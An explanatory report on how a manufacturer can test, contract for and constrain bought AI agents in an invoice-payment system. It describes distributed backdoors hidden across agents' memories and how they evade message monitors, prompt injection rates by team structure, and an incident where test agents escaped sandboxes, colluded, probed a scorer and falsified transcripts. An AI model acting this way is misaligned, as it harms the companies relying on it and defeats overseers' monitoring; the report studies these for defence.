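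The attack in their main experiments comes from *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The attacker splits a harmful program into encrypted pieces and hides them in the output of several tools. Each agent stores the pieces along with its ordinary results. After the agents finish, the attacker's software collects the pieces from their memories, reassembles the program and runs it. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on two sets of 100 tasks. The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs, and the share of tasks the agents completed correctly changed by no more than five percentage points. On a harder set of tasks, success fell to between 51% and 77%, because the agents often failed to reach the poisoned tools.

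This attacker must control several tools, influence the task the agents receive, and read all their memories afterwards. In the purchasing system, no vendor can read the memories of all three agents, so this exact attack is unlikely. But a joint trial with ordinary purchases would probably miss a backdoor of this kind, because the success rate was close to zero when Zhu and colleagues poisoned the tools and left the task unchanged.

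Hu and Wang disguised the pieces as ordinary report text and ran the attack 50 times on each of four models. It succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, and checks on single messages made no difference. They then tried broader checks on one of the models:

| Check | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Each message separately | 0 |
| All messages at once | 0 |
| A language model that tries to reconstruct the hidden content | 6 |
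| An existing prompt injection detector, given all messages | 10 |
| A check that already knows the attacker's encoding | 50 |

In practice, nobody would know the encoding in advance, and Hu and Wang present the last row as an upper limit rather than a usable defence. Even with a complete log, somebody therefore has to know what to calculate from it. This is easier for payments than for hidden code, because the manufacturer can add up the orders to each supplier every week, or list the account numbers whose only source is a web page. The experiments covered only program code in three pieces, so they don't show how well such totals would work against an attacker who knew about them.

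A second study of the same attack, *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict these results. It recorded 2,082 runs with five open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. The attack succeeded in 428 runs, and a simple classifier flagged 99.5% of those, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. The attacker's software assembled the program only after the last step, so there would usually have been time to stop the attack.

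The pieces looked different in the two studies. Fernandez Arias and colleagues left them encrypted, so they appeared as long strings of random characters in otherwise normal text. When the researchers rewrote the pieces as ordinary words, the classifier caught 65.2% of the attacks, and only 44.4% when it couldn't use the length of the text. A version trained on one set of tools also failed almost completely on another. The manufacturer could easily watch for unusually long or garbled messages, but a careful attacker would avoid sending them.

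The study reports false positive rates of 1.1% for runs with no hidden pieces and 27.6% for all runs in which no attack succeeded. Most of the false alarms behind the higher rate came from runs containing pieces of the attack that were never assembled, and the manufacturer would want to know about those runs too. However, the classifier could read every agent's reasoning and tool results, whereas the manufacturer sees only the messages that pass through its coordinating agent.

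### Agents that check one another

A second agent is useful as a check only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of ten agents has a 2% chance of a fault that testing has missed. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one agent has a fault is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

If all ten agents run on the same model and the fault is in that model, the chance of a failure is only 2%, but all ten agents then fail together. The average number of faulty agents is 0.2, the same as when each agent has an independent 2% chance of being faulty. Sharing a model makes failures less frequent, but when one happens, no working agent is left to detect it.

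The contract and payment agents share a model, as the comparison of their inventories showed. Suppose each of them misreads the payment clause for 2% of invoices, and a wrong payment goes out only when both misread the same one. With 20,000 invoices a year, the result depends heavily on how many of their errors have a common cause:

| Errors with a common cause | Both agents wrong | Wrong payments a year |
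|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 8 |
| One in ten | 0.23% | 46 |
| All | 2% | 400 |

These figures are illustrative, but they show that even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. The manufacturer can measure the real overlap by giving both agents the same 1,000 difficult clauses. If each agent misreads 20 and the errors are independent, the two would share fewer than one error on average. If they share ten, the second agent catches only half of the first one's mistakes.

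Moving one agent to a different model should help, though faults can pass between models through training data. Reid and colleagues also warn of conformity bias, the tendency of agents to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. The contract agent should therefore read the clause and give its answer before it sees the payment agent's answer.

### The stand-in test

The manufacturer wrote the coordinating agent, so it can disconnect any of the bought agents and put a program of its own in that agent's place. The program returns answers in the usual format, and the tester decides what is wrong with them. The test needs no help from the vendors:

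1. Run several hundred ordinary purchases through the real agents, using the test payment system. Save every message and count the wrong orders, to get a baseline.
2. Replace the research agent with a stand-in that replays its saved answers with one change. The change could be a false account number, a price ten times too high, or a sentence telling the payment agent that an employee has already approved the order.
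3. Follow the error. Record whether the coordinating agent passed it on, whether the next agent used it, whether any agent questioned it, and whether it reached a payment order.
4. Repeat this with a stand-in for each of the other agents, including the coordinating agent. Then make the contract and payment agents give the same wrong answer, to imitate a fault in their shared model.
5. Divide a forbidden outcome among several messages that the rules allow individually, as with the three orders of €9,000.
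6. Run the tests again at regular intervals, and whenever a supplier changes its model, instructions, tools or router.

For each message, the log should record the sender, the recipient, the time, the full text and the purchase it relates to. It should also name the document that each account number and amount came from. In the example of the hacked website, this entry would have shown that the new account number came from a web page.

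Suppose the stand-in for the research agent sends a false account number in 300 runs. The coordinating agent passes it on in 270, and the payment agent puts it into an order in 90. The check against the supplier records stops 88 of these orders but misses two in which the false number belonged to another approved supplier. The failure rate is 0.7%, but it would have been 30% without that check. The manufacturer would learn that the agents themselves offer little protection, and that it must not let them edit the supplier records.

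The stand-in test shows how the system handles a bad agent, but not whether any of the real agents is bad, and it covers only the errors the tester thought of. The manufacturer therefore still needs the separate tests of each agent. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. After the simulated purchases, the next stage could be a few small real ones, with an employee approving each payment.

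### How the connections between agents affect the result

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest published evidence. It is a set of 300 attacks on teams of four agents working in finance, law, healthcare, education and news. The researchers ran the attacks with ten models and several ways of organising the team. To create a bad agent, they changed its standing instructions so that it gave wrong or disruptive answers. The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack in AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems.

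| Attack | Central coordinator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in data | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One bad agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Agents that work together against the system | 4% | 13% | 3% |

A central coordinator halved the success of hidden instructions but made little difference against a bad agent. This may be because a coordinator with its own plan is less likely to follow a stray instruction but still has to rely on the answers it gets. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't assume that the purchasing system's central coordinator will contain a compromised vendor. The advantage may also depend on the software. In CrewAI, another framework, the centrally coordinated and sequential teams had almost the same average safety score, at 37% and 36%.

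Some of the low figures in the table don't indicate safety. With GPT-4o and a central coordinator, 8% of the hidden instructions succeeded, but the agents refused only 2%. In the other 90%, they tried to carry out the instruction and failed, and a more capable model might have succeeded. The figures for agents working together are low partly because, in several cases, one agent completed its harmful task and the other did not. All ten models are also older than those a vendor would probably use in late 2026, so the differences between structures are more useful to the manufacturer than the rates.

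Kavathekar and colleagues also describe the central coordinator as a single point of failure. The manufacturer should therefore run the most tests with the stand-in for its own coordinating agent, because it can send false instructions to all three other agents. If a vendor later lets its agent contact another vendor's agent directly, the earlier results will no longer apply, and the manufacturer's log will not include the messages between them.

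## Ask the supplier for access, documents and contract terms

The manufacturer's tests can't rule out an occasional model substitution or a backdoor. The payment vendor, or a company behind it, could narrow these gaps by granting more access, showing its records or accepting stricter contract terms.

### Six things to request

The table starts with the requests that suppliers can grant most easily. The last column is a rough estimate based on the cost to the supplier.

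| Request | What it would reveal | Cost to the supplier | When a small buyer can expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Nothing new, but earlier test results stay relevant for longer | Keeping an old version in service | Often, until the developer retires that version |
| Training and evaluation records | What the supplier trained on, what it tested and what failed | Little for a summary, much more for data that contains secrets or personal details | A summary before signing, the data itself rarely |
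| Output probabilities | How close the agent came to giving a different answer | The model becomes easier to copy | If the model's developer already offers them |
| Fine-tuning access | Abilities that the model doesn't show in ordinary use | Computing time, and checks against misuse | If the developer sells it, but rarely for a finished agent |
| Private installation | What software the agent contains, which addresses it contacts and what it sends them | A separate copy to maintain, and exposure of code and instructions | At a higher price, mainly for agents built on open-weight models |
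| Independent inspection under confidentiality | Potentially the code, data and weights, depending on the terms | Staff time and the risk of a leak | Rarely alone, more often if several customers share an auditor |

A vendor can change an agent's instructions and tools even when the model version is fixed, so the manufacturer should ask for a version number that covers the whole agent.

Output probabilities can reveal a weakness that a pass/fail result would miss. Suppose the payment agent writes the correct account number on two invoices, with a probability of 99.99% on the first and 97% on the second. Both orders pass, but if the manufacturer repeated the second, the agent would write the wrong number about three times in 100. The probabilities show this in a single run. The payment vendor can share them only if the developer's API supplies them.

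With a private installation, the agent's software runs in the manufacturer's own cloud account. The closed model stays on the developer's servers, but requests to it leave from the manufacturer's network. The manufacturer could then read each request's destination and model name, as the developer who identified Cursor's model did. If a request goes to a router, the manufacturer still couldn't see where the router sends it next.

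Fine-tuning and an inspection of the weights are requests for the research vendor, since the payment vendor only rents its model.

### The argument that outside testing is not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, even if customers will only ever use the system as a black box. Testers can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter. Tests can reveal faults, but without further assumptions they can't prove that there are none, however many the system passes.

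Outside testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the payment agent passes a prompt injection test only because a filter removed the injection, the protection could disappear when the vendor replaces the filter. Asking the agent for its reasons helps little, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models made them.

The paper illustrates the value of inside access with a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An outside tester can only look for flattery in conversations, but a tester with access to the model's activations can check whether a classifier can tell from them which political views the user has expressed. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to those views. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations that show no flattery, although a classifier can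 also fail because it is badly designed.

An auditor can use the supplier's own test results to concentrate on what the supplier hasn't tested, and details of the training to trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

### The argument for black-box access as the minimum

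*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, defends outside testing. Developers can use the same data and training procedure and still end up with models that differ in accuracy or fairness. Documents about the training therefore can't establish how the finished model behaves, so an auditor has to test the model itself. The paper compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and testing with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

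Outside tests are also easy to repeat and don't depend on how the system works. If the payment vendor moves to another model, the manufacturer can run the same kinds of invoice through the new version, whereas an inspection of the old model's weights would no longer apply.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether its working practices are sound. They differ from Casper and colleagues mainly on how much more access auditors should routinely get. They think auditors often don't need full access to the training process, because an audit procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

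Both arguments are stronger for someone buying an agent. The model's weights wouldn't show how the vendor's instructions and tools affect what the agent does with an invoice, so the manufacturer has to test the finished agent whatever other access it gets. But an agent also has more hidden parts than a model, and testing the whole agent can't show which part caused a result.

The decisive evidence in Anthropic's auditing game came from the training data, so the manufacturer should ask the research vendor for its training examples before asking for the weights.

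### What suppliers fear and how an auditor can protect them

Suppliers have reasons to refuse access. Each additional level of access makes it easier for an outsider to rebuild the product, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret of all. The data may contain personal information, and somebody who learns a system's weaknesses could exploit them. Letting outsiders fine-tune the model is also risky, because a small number of harmful examples can undo most of its safety training.

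Casper and colleagues add that an inspection could expose poor performance or careless management, which might damage the supplier's reputation or make it legally liable. The manufacturer therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether the supplier is protecting a trade secret or hiding a problem.

They describe three kinds of safeguard:

- **Remote access.** The auditor sends an analysis to the supplier's servers, which run it on the real model and return the results. The weights never leave, although some results could still let the auditor reconstruct them, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes about particular requests.
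- **On-site inspection.** The auditor works on the supplier's premises and takes no copies away. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
- **Legal duties.** The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and declares any conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They argue that these measures could make an auditor no riskier than the supplier's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They infer this from other industries rather than from measurements, and they acknowledge that AI companies don't yet have widespread norms for secure audits.

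A form of remote access would suit the research vendor. The vendor gives an auditor a few invented training examples in the same format as the real ones. The auditor writes a program that searches them for account numbers, payment instructions and unfamiliar company names. The vendor then runs the program on the real data while the auditor watches, so neither the auditor nor the manufacturer needs a copy of the data. The vendor could still leave out incriminating files, so the auditor should compare the number of examples searched with the number in the vendor's training records.

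### Why the developer's safety report does not cover the agent

When the manufacturer asks for evidence of safety, the payment vendor may send the model developer's published safety report, or system card. That report covers tests the developer ran with its own instructions, tools and settings. The vendor has since added its instructions, an invoice reader, a payment tool and a router, and the developer did not test that combination. The vendor may also be using an older version of the model, and if it fine-tuned the model, it may have weakened the safeguards.

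The report probably also covers different risks. A developer may have checked carefully whether its model helps people build weapons but not whether it detects a changed account number. A model that works as its developer intended can still contribute to a wrong payment if the vendor has instructed it to accept whatever is on the invoice.

The manufacturer can still use the report to check the vendor's choice of model. If the developer doesn't list Polish among the supported languages, or advises against using the model for financial decisions, the vendor should explain why it chose that model. For the agent as a whole, the manufacturer needs the vendor's own test results, with the agent's version, the tools it could use, the number of tasks and every type of failure.

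### What European law gives the buyer

Articles 25 and 53 of the EU AI Act deal with information for other companies in the supply chain. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into its own AI system. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits and include the items listed in Annex XII, such as the model's intended tasks, licence, input format and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data.

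This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but for models released before then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law still protects trade secrets. It also exempts many open-source models from this duty, so the research vendor may have to rely on whatever the developer of its base model has published.

The developer must provide the documentation to the payment vendor, which builds the model into a product. The manufacturer only uses that product, so it has no claim to the documents under Article 53 and has to get them through its contract with the vendor. For the coordinating agent, however, the manufacturer itself builds a model into a system, so it can ask that model's developer for the documentation directly.

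Article 25 goes further, but it concerns high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI components, tools and services that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the law. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the makers of a framework such as Mastra would not have to sign such an agreement.

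The Act lists choosing between job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying a company's invoices. If the manufacturer adapted its research agent to rank applicants, it could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would then have to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The manufacturer should check for such a statement before it signs.

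Article 25 doesn't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

### What Illinois and California add

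Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

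The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, much as Casper and colleagues suggest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

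From 2028, the manufacturer may therefore be able to read an audit report on the developer of the model its payment agent runs on. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the law doesn't require the auditor to test the model. Theft by an unsupervised model counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A wrong payment for valves would fall far below those thresholds. The law doesn't cover the payment vendor or its router, because neither trained a model of that size.

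The manufacturer couldn't sue under the Act either, because only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. New York's law has the same restriction. Penalties go to a state fund.

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026, one of which, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Earlier drafts gave 2027, so older summaries may have the wrong year.

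An audit is covered if it examines the controls a company needs to comply with California law. A private inspection of the payment agent's accuracy probably wouldn't qualify, so the manufacturer couldn't assume that the auditor had registered. Registration also doesn't mean that the state endorses the auditor.

AB 1405 is still a useful model for a private audit. It bars auditors from assessing their own work and excludes anyone the audited company employed in a relevant job during the previous 12 months. The report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, not to its customers, so the manufacturer would need a contract term entitling it to a copy.

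The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems and models. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, says it takes effect on 1 January. The manufacturer could then ask the vendor whether such an organisation has assessed the payment agent, but the vendor wouldn't have to take part in the scheme.

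### A contract for the payment agent

None of these laws entitles the manufacturer to know which model handles its invoices or to see the router's records, so it has to negotiate for both. The table gives the substance of eight terms, with time limits the two companies can adjust. A lawyer would still have to write the final wording.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | How the manufacturer could detect a breach | When the term helps |
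|---|---|---|---|
| Named model and version | To use only the stated model and version, with no compressed or fallback version unless the contract lists it | Identity tests, and checks of sample orders against the developer's records | Before harm, if the manufacturer detects the breach in time |
| Notice of changes | To give 30 days' notice of a new model, instruction, tool, skill or router, and let the manufacturer test it first | Repeating practice invoices each month, though small changes may escape | Before harm |
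| Sub-suppliers and routers | To name every company that handles the data, and add none without approval | Comparing the vendor's list of data processors, planting bait, or watching traffic from a private installation | Before harm |
| Logs | To keep each request, answer and tool call for two years, with its time and version, and hand over entries within two days | Asking for the entries behind randomly chosen orders | Mainly afterwards, as evidence |
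| Audit rights | To admit an independent auditor once a year and after any serious incident, and share the report | A refusal is obvious, but hidden files are not | Before harm if the audit finds a fault, otherwise afterwards |
| Incident notice | To report suspected tampering, leaked credentials or wrong payments within 24 hours of learning of them | Public reports, other customers or the use of planted credentials | Afterwards, to limit further losses |
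| Liability | To pay for losses that the vendor or its suppliers cause, and carry insurance | The vendor rejects a valid claim or can't show its insurance | Only afterwards |
| Exit | To let the manufacturer leave without penalty after a breach or an unacceptable change, hand over its logs and delete its data | Missing logs are obvious, but a retained copy of the data is not | Afterwards, to limit further losses |

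The contract binds only the vendor, so the vendor should impose matching terms on its own suppliers and accept responsibility for their breaches. A large developer that offers every customer the same terms may not agree to give the vendor 30 days' notice. In that case, the vendor can promise to pass on any notice the same day and to stay on the old version for as long as the developer allows.

### Checking the vendor's records

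Random checks of the records can catch a supplier that behaves well only during tests. Each month, the manufacturer picks 50 payment orders that the agent has already prepared and asks for the developer's record of each request. If a share π of requests went to another model, the chance of finding at least one among m orders is

$$1-(1-\pi)^m$$

If a router diverts 5% of requests, a check of 50 orders has about a 92% chance of finding at least one diverted request. If it diverts only 1%, the chance falls to about 39%, and the manufacturer would need to check about 300 orders to reach 95%. Because the manufacturer chooses the orders afterwards, the supplier can't prepare for these checks by serving the right model to anything that looks like a test.

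The records have to come from the developer, and if the router buys access through its own account, the vendor may have none to show. The manufacturer should check this before signing. Otherwise, it will have a right to evidence that the vendor can't produce.

The contract should also specify who has to prove what. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which stands until somebody produces enough evidence against it. Normally the manufacturer would have to prove that the vendor had substituted a model, even though other companies hold almost all the records. The contract could instead require the vendor to produce the developer's records after one failed identity test. If the vendor produced nothing and a second test of a different kind also failed, the contract would treat the model as substituted. An honest vendor could use the records to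 clear itself if its unusual instructions had caused a false alarm.

### Terms that only pay for the damage

A right to compensation is worth only what the vendor must pay and is able to pay. Even after 3,000 tests without a failure, the manufacturer can't rule out 20 wrong payments a year, which would cost €80,000 at an average invoice of €4,000. If the vendor limits its liability to one year's fees of €30,000, the manufacturer would have to recover the other €50,000 from whoever received the money. A higher limit helps only if the vendor has the money or insurance to pay it.

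A contract term that requires the vendor to report incidents is worth having, because the vendor may hear of a compromised package or a stolen key weeks before the manufacturer would. However, a vendor that hides a leak may never be found out, and a vendor can't report tampering it hasn't noticed.

A small buyer may get only a few changes to the vendor's standard contract. It should first ask for a named version of the agent, notice of changes, a list of sub-suppliers and the logs. An honest vendor can provide these with relatively little effort, and they make breaches of the other terms easier to prove. Unlimited liability is much harder to get and does not directly prevent harm.

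The manufacturer can test the exit term during the trial period. It asks the vendor for a full export of the logs, cancels the agent's access to the test payment system, and has its own staff process a day's invoices without the agent. If the export is incomplete or the staff can't keep up, the manufacturer will find it hard to leave after a real breach, even if the contract allows it to.

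## Limit the agent's permissions and watch for changes

Suppose the payment agent has passed every check: its answers match the promised model, 3,000 practice invoices produced no wrong payment, and the vendor has agreed to the contract terms. The agent may still contain a backdoor whose trigger never came up, and its router could begin altering orders next month. The manufacturer can't rule out either problem from outside, but it can limit how much money and information the agent can reach. These limits apply to every order, so they help whether a wrong one comes from a backdoor, a router or an ordinary mistake.

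*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes a similar hypothetical purchasing system. An organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its job.

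The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying invoices hardly qualifies. The manufacturer can follow this advice more closely if the agent only prepares orders and the manufacturer's own payment system controls which ones are sent.

### Ordinary limits, applied to the payment agent

Most of the useful limits are older than AI agents. Companies already use them for new employees and outside contractors.

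The payment agent needs a credential (a key or token) to log in to the manufacturer's system. A narrow, short-lived credential might cover one invoice, expire after 15 minutes and allow the agent only to create a draft order. Anyone who copied it in transit would gain almost nothing, whereas a permanent key to the payment system could still work months later. The system should also check the agent's permission at every call. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit an approval that a system granted at start-up and never reviewed.

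Each of the three bought agents should have its own login and working area, so that a fault in the research agent doesn't expose the payment system. The test payment system and the real one need different credentials. No agent should be able to edit the logs.

The manufacturer can block network access by default for its coordinating agent and for any agent it hosts in a private installation, so that they can contact only the addresses on a list. It can't do this for an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, so it has to limit what it sends to that agent. For example, the payment agent needs the price and payment terms from a contract, but not the whole document.

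A person should approve any irreversible action before the agent takes it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. A bank transfer can be just as hard to reverse. CyberScoop notes that the six agencies want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could misjudge both an order and whether a person should review it.

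Having staff approve every invoice would take up most of the time the agent saves. The manufacturer's 20,000 invoices a year come to about 80 per working day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take nearly seven hours a day. If 10 of the 80 are for more than €10,000, checking only those would take 50 minutes.

The off switch belongs in the manufacturer's own systems, where it works without the vendor's help. It should cancel the agent's credentials, stop the coordinating agent from sending it tasks, and freeze orders that haven't gone out yet.

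### Fixed rules outside the model

An agent's instructions can tell it never to pay an unknown account, but a prompt injection or a backdoor can override them. A rule in the payment system is harder to get around because the model doesn't run it. The manufacturer could let the system release an order without approval only if

$$k \in R_s \;\wedge\; a \le \min(v,\, 10{,}000) \;\wedge\; a + W_s \le 20{,}000 \;\wedge\; a + D \le 160{,}000$$

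Here a is the amount in euros and k is the account number. R_s is the set of accounts on record for supplier s, and v is the amount still unpaid on the purchase order. W_s is what the system has paid supplier s without approval in the past seven days, and D is what it has paid all suppliers without approval that day. An order that fails any of the four conditions goes to an employee.

The supplier and the unpaid amount must come from the manufacturer's own purchase order. If the system took them from the payment agent's reading of the invoice, the agent could supply both sides of the comparison. Matching the account to the supplier also catches a payment to the wrong approved supplier. The weekly total catches split payments. If the agent submitted three €9,000 payment orders to one supplier in a week, the third would go to an employee for review.

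Wu, Zhang and colleagues built a more general version, described in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026). Their system turns each proposed action into a logical formula, and a solver (a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once) checks it against fixed safety rules before the action can run. They assumed that the model was the attacker and knew all the rules. In a test with financial transfers, the models tried to split forbidden payments into small ones and to change the rules. No attack succeeded, the system blocked no legitimate transfers, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

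These results come from scenarios that Wu and colleagues designed. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the checker and the agent can't alter the checker. Even then, the checker enforces only the rules it has been given. If the manufacturer forgot to include a rule limiting the weekly total, even a perfect solver would approve all three €9,000 orders.

### The largest possible loss

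These figures are illustrative. The manufacturer pays about 80 invoices each working day, averaging €4,000, for a total of about €320,000. The 70 smaller orders account for €140,000 of this, so the daily limit of €160,000 does not interrupt ordinary work. The company's main bank account holds €3 million.

| Limits in place | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| None, and the agent can release payments to any account | €3,000,000 |
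| Approval above €10,000 and the daily limit, with nobody noticing for five working days | €800,000 |
| The same limits, with an employee reviewing the payments every evening | €160,000 |
| All four rules, if the attacker controls one recorded supplier account | €20,000 a week |

A cap limits the loss per day, so the total also depends on how soon somebody checks. The €20,000 loss in the last row is less than the €30,000 the vendor might have agreed to cover, but it would exceed €30,000 if the fraud continued into a second week.

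The table assumes that employees reject every bad order they see and that no agent can edit the supplier records. If the payment agent, or another agent that influences it, could add accounts, the last row would rise to €160,000 a day. The manufacturer could also pay suppliers from a separate bank account and top it up each morning with €320,000. That limit would hold even if an attacker got past the payment system's own rules.

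None of this protects information. An agent that has read a confidential price can pass it on without creating an order, so it is even more important to send the agent as little information as possible.

### A reputable developer's agents broke out of a test

These limits are needed even when the model comes from a well-known developer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

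According to OpenAI, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could all install software from a shared internal store. On 8 July they began using a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

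METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared store, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

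Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The manufacturer should therefore give the payment agent an easy way to hand back an invoice it can't match. An agent that has to produce an order for every invoice has more reason to find a way around the rules.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the test but said there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, investigators found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not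 connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR states that OpenAI did not remove anything important to the conclusions without disclosing it. The attack itself isn't in dispute, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

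### How the test differs from a bought agent

The incident is poor evidence of how often the payment agent would misbehave. OpenAI had asked its models to exploit software, switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions of its coding product, Codex. In these preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. Like the results in a developer's safety report, that improvement may not carry over to the payment agent. The manufacturer could ask which of the developer's safeguards the vendor has kept.

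In one respect, the payment agent is in a more dangerous position than the agents in the test, because it starts with a valid login to the payment system. The test agents had to find flaws and stolen tokens before they could do any harm.

### What the manufacturer can monitor

The manufacturer sees every action inside its own systems and every message that passes through its coordinating agent. Without any special software, it can count:

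- orders that the fixed rules blocked, and which rule each one broke
- orders just below €10,000, which may mean that somebody is avoiding approval
- requests to pay an account that first appeared in an email, an invoice or a web page
- invoices that the agent handed back, and how long it took over the others
- differences between the agent's report and the order it created

The last count must use the payment system's record of the order, not the agent's account of what it did. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. They could make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so the two reports disagree on how much the falsification mattered. Using a log that the agent can't write to removes the need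 to settle that disagreement.

Messages alone are weaker evidence than actions, since reading all of them at once rarely exposed the hidden code in Hu and Wang's experiments.

### Detectors that learn from an agent's steps

A detector can also be trained to recognize a misbehaving agent from records of its work. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) used 1,198 traces, which are records of each step an agent took. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and worked on tasks such as web research and fixing code. Half of the traces contained a simulated backdoor. Software reduced each trace to 51 numbers describing features such as how long the steps took, the order of tool use, and how much data went in and out. A classifier was trained on 80% of the traces and tested on the rest.

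| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on one model, tested on the same model | 92.7% |
| Trained on one model, tested on the other five | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of the six single-model detectors | 62.8% |
| Trained on all six models | 89.8% |
| Trained on all six and told which model was running | 90.6% |

A detector trained on one model was no more useful on the others than a coin toss, which would score 50%, mainly because it relied heavily on timing, which differs widely between models. Some of that difference may come from the companies' servers, since each model ran on different hardware. If the payment vendor's router switched to another model, a detector trained on the original could therefore stop working without anyone noticing.

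Sanna recommends telling the detector which model is running, but the manufacturer has only the vendor's word for that. The table suggests that the detector works almost as well without this information. Training on all six models without naming them lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, or about two of the roughly 240 test traces. The training set would still have to include the payment agent's model.

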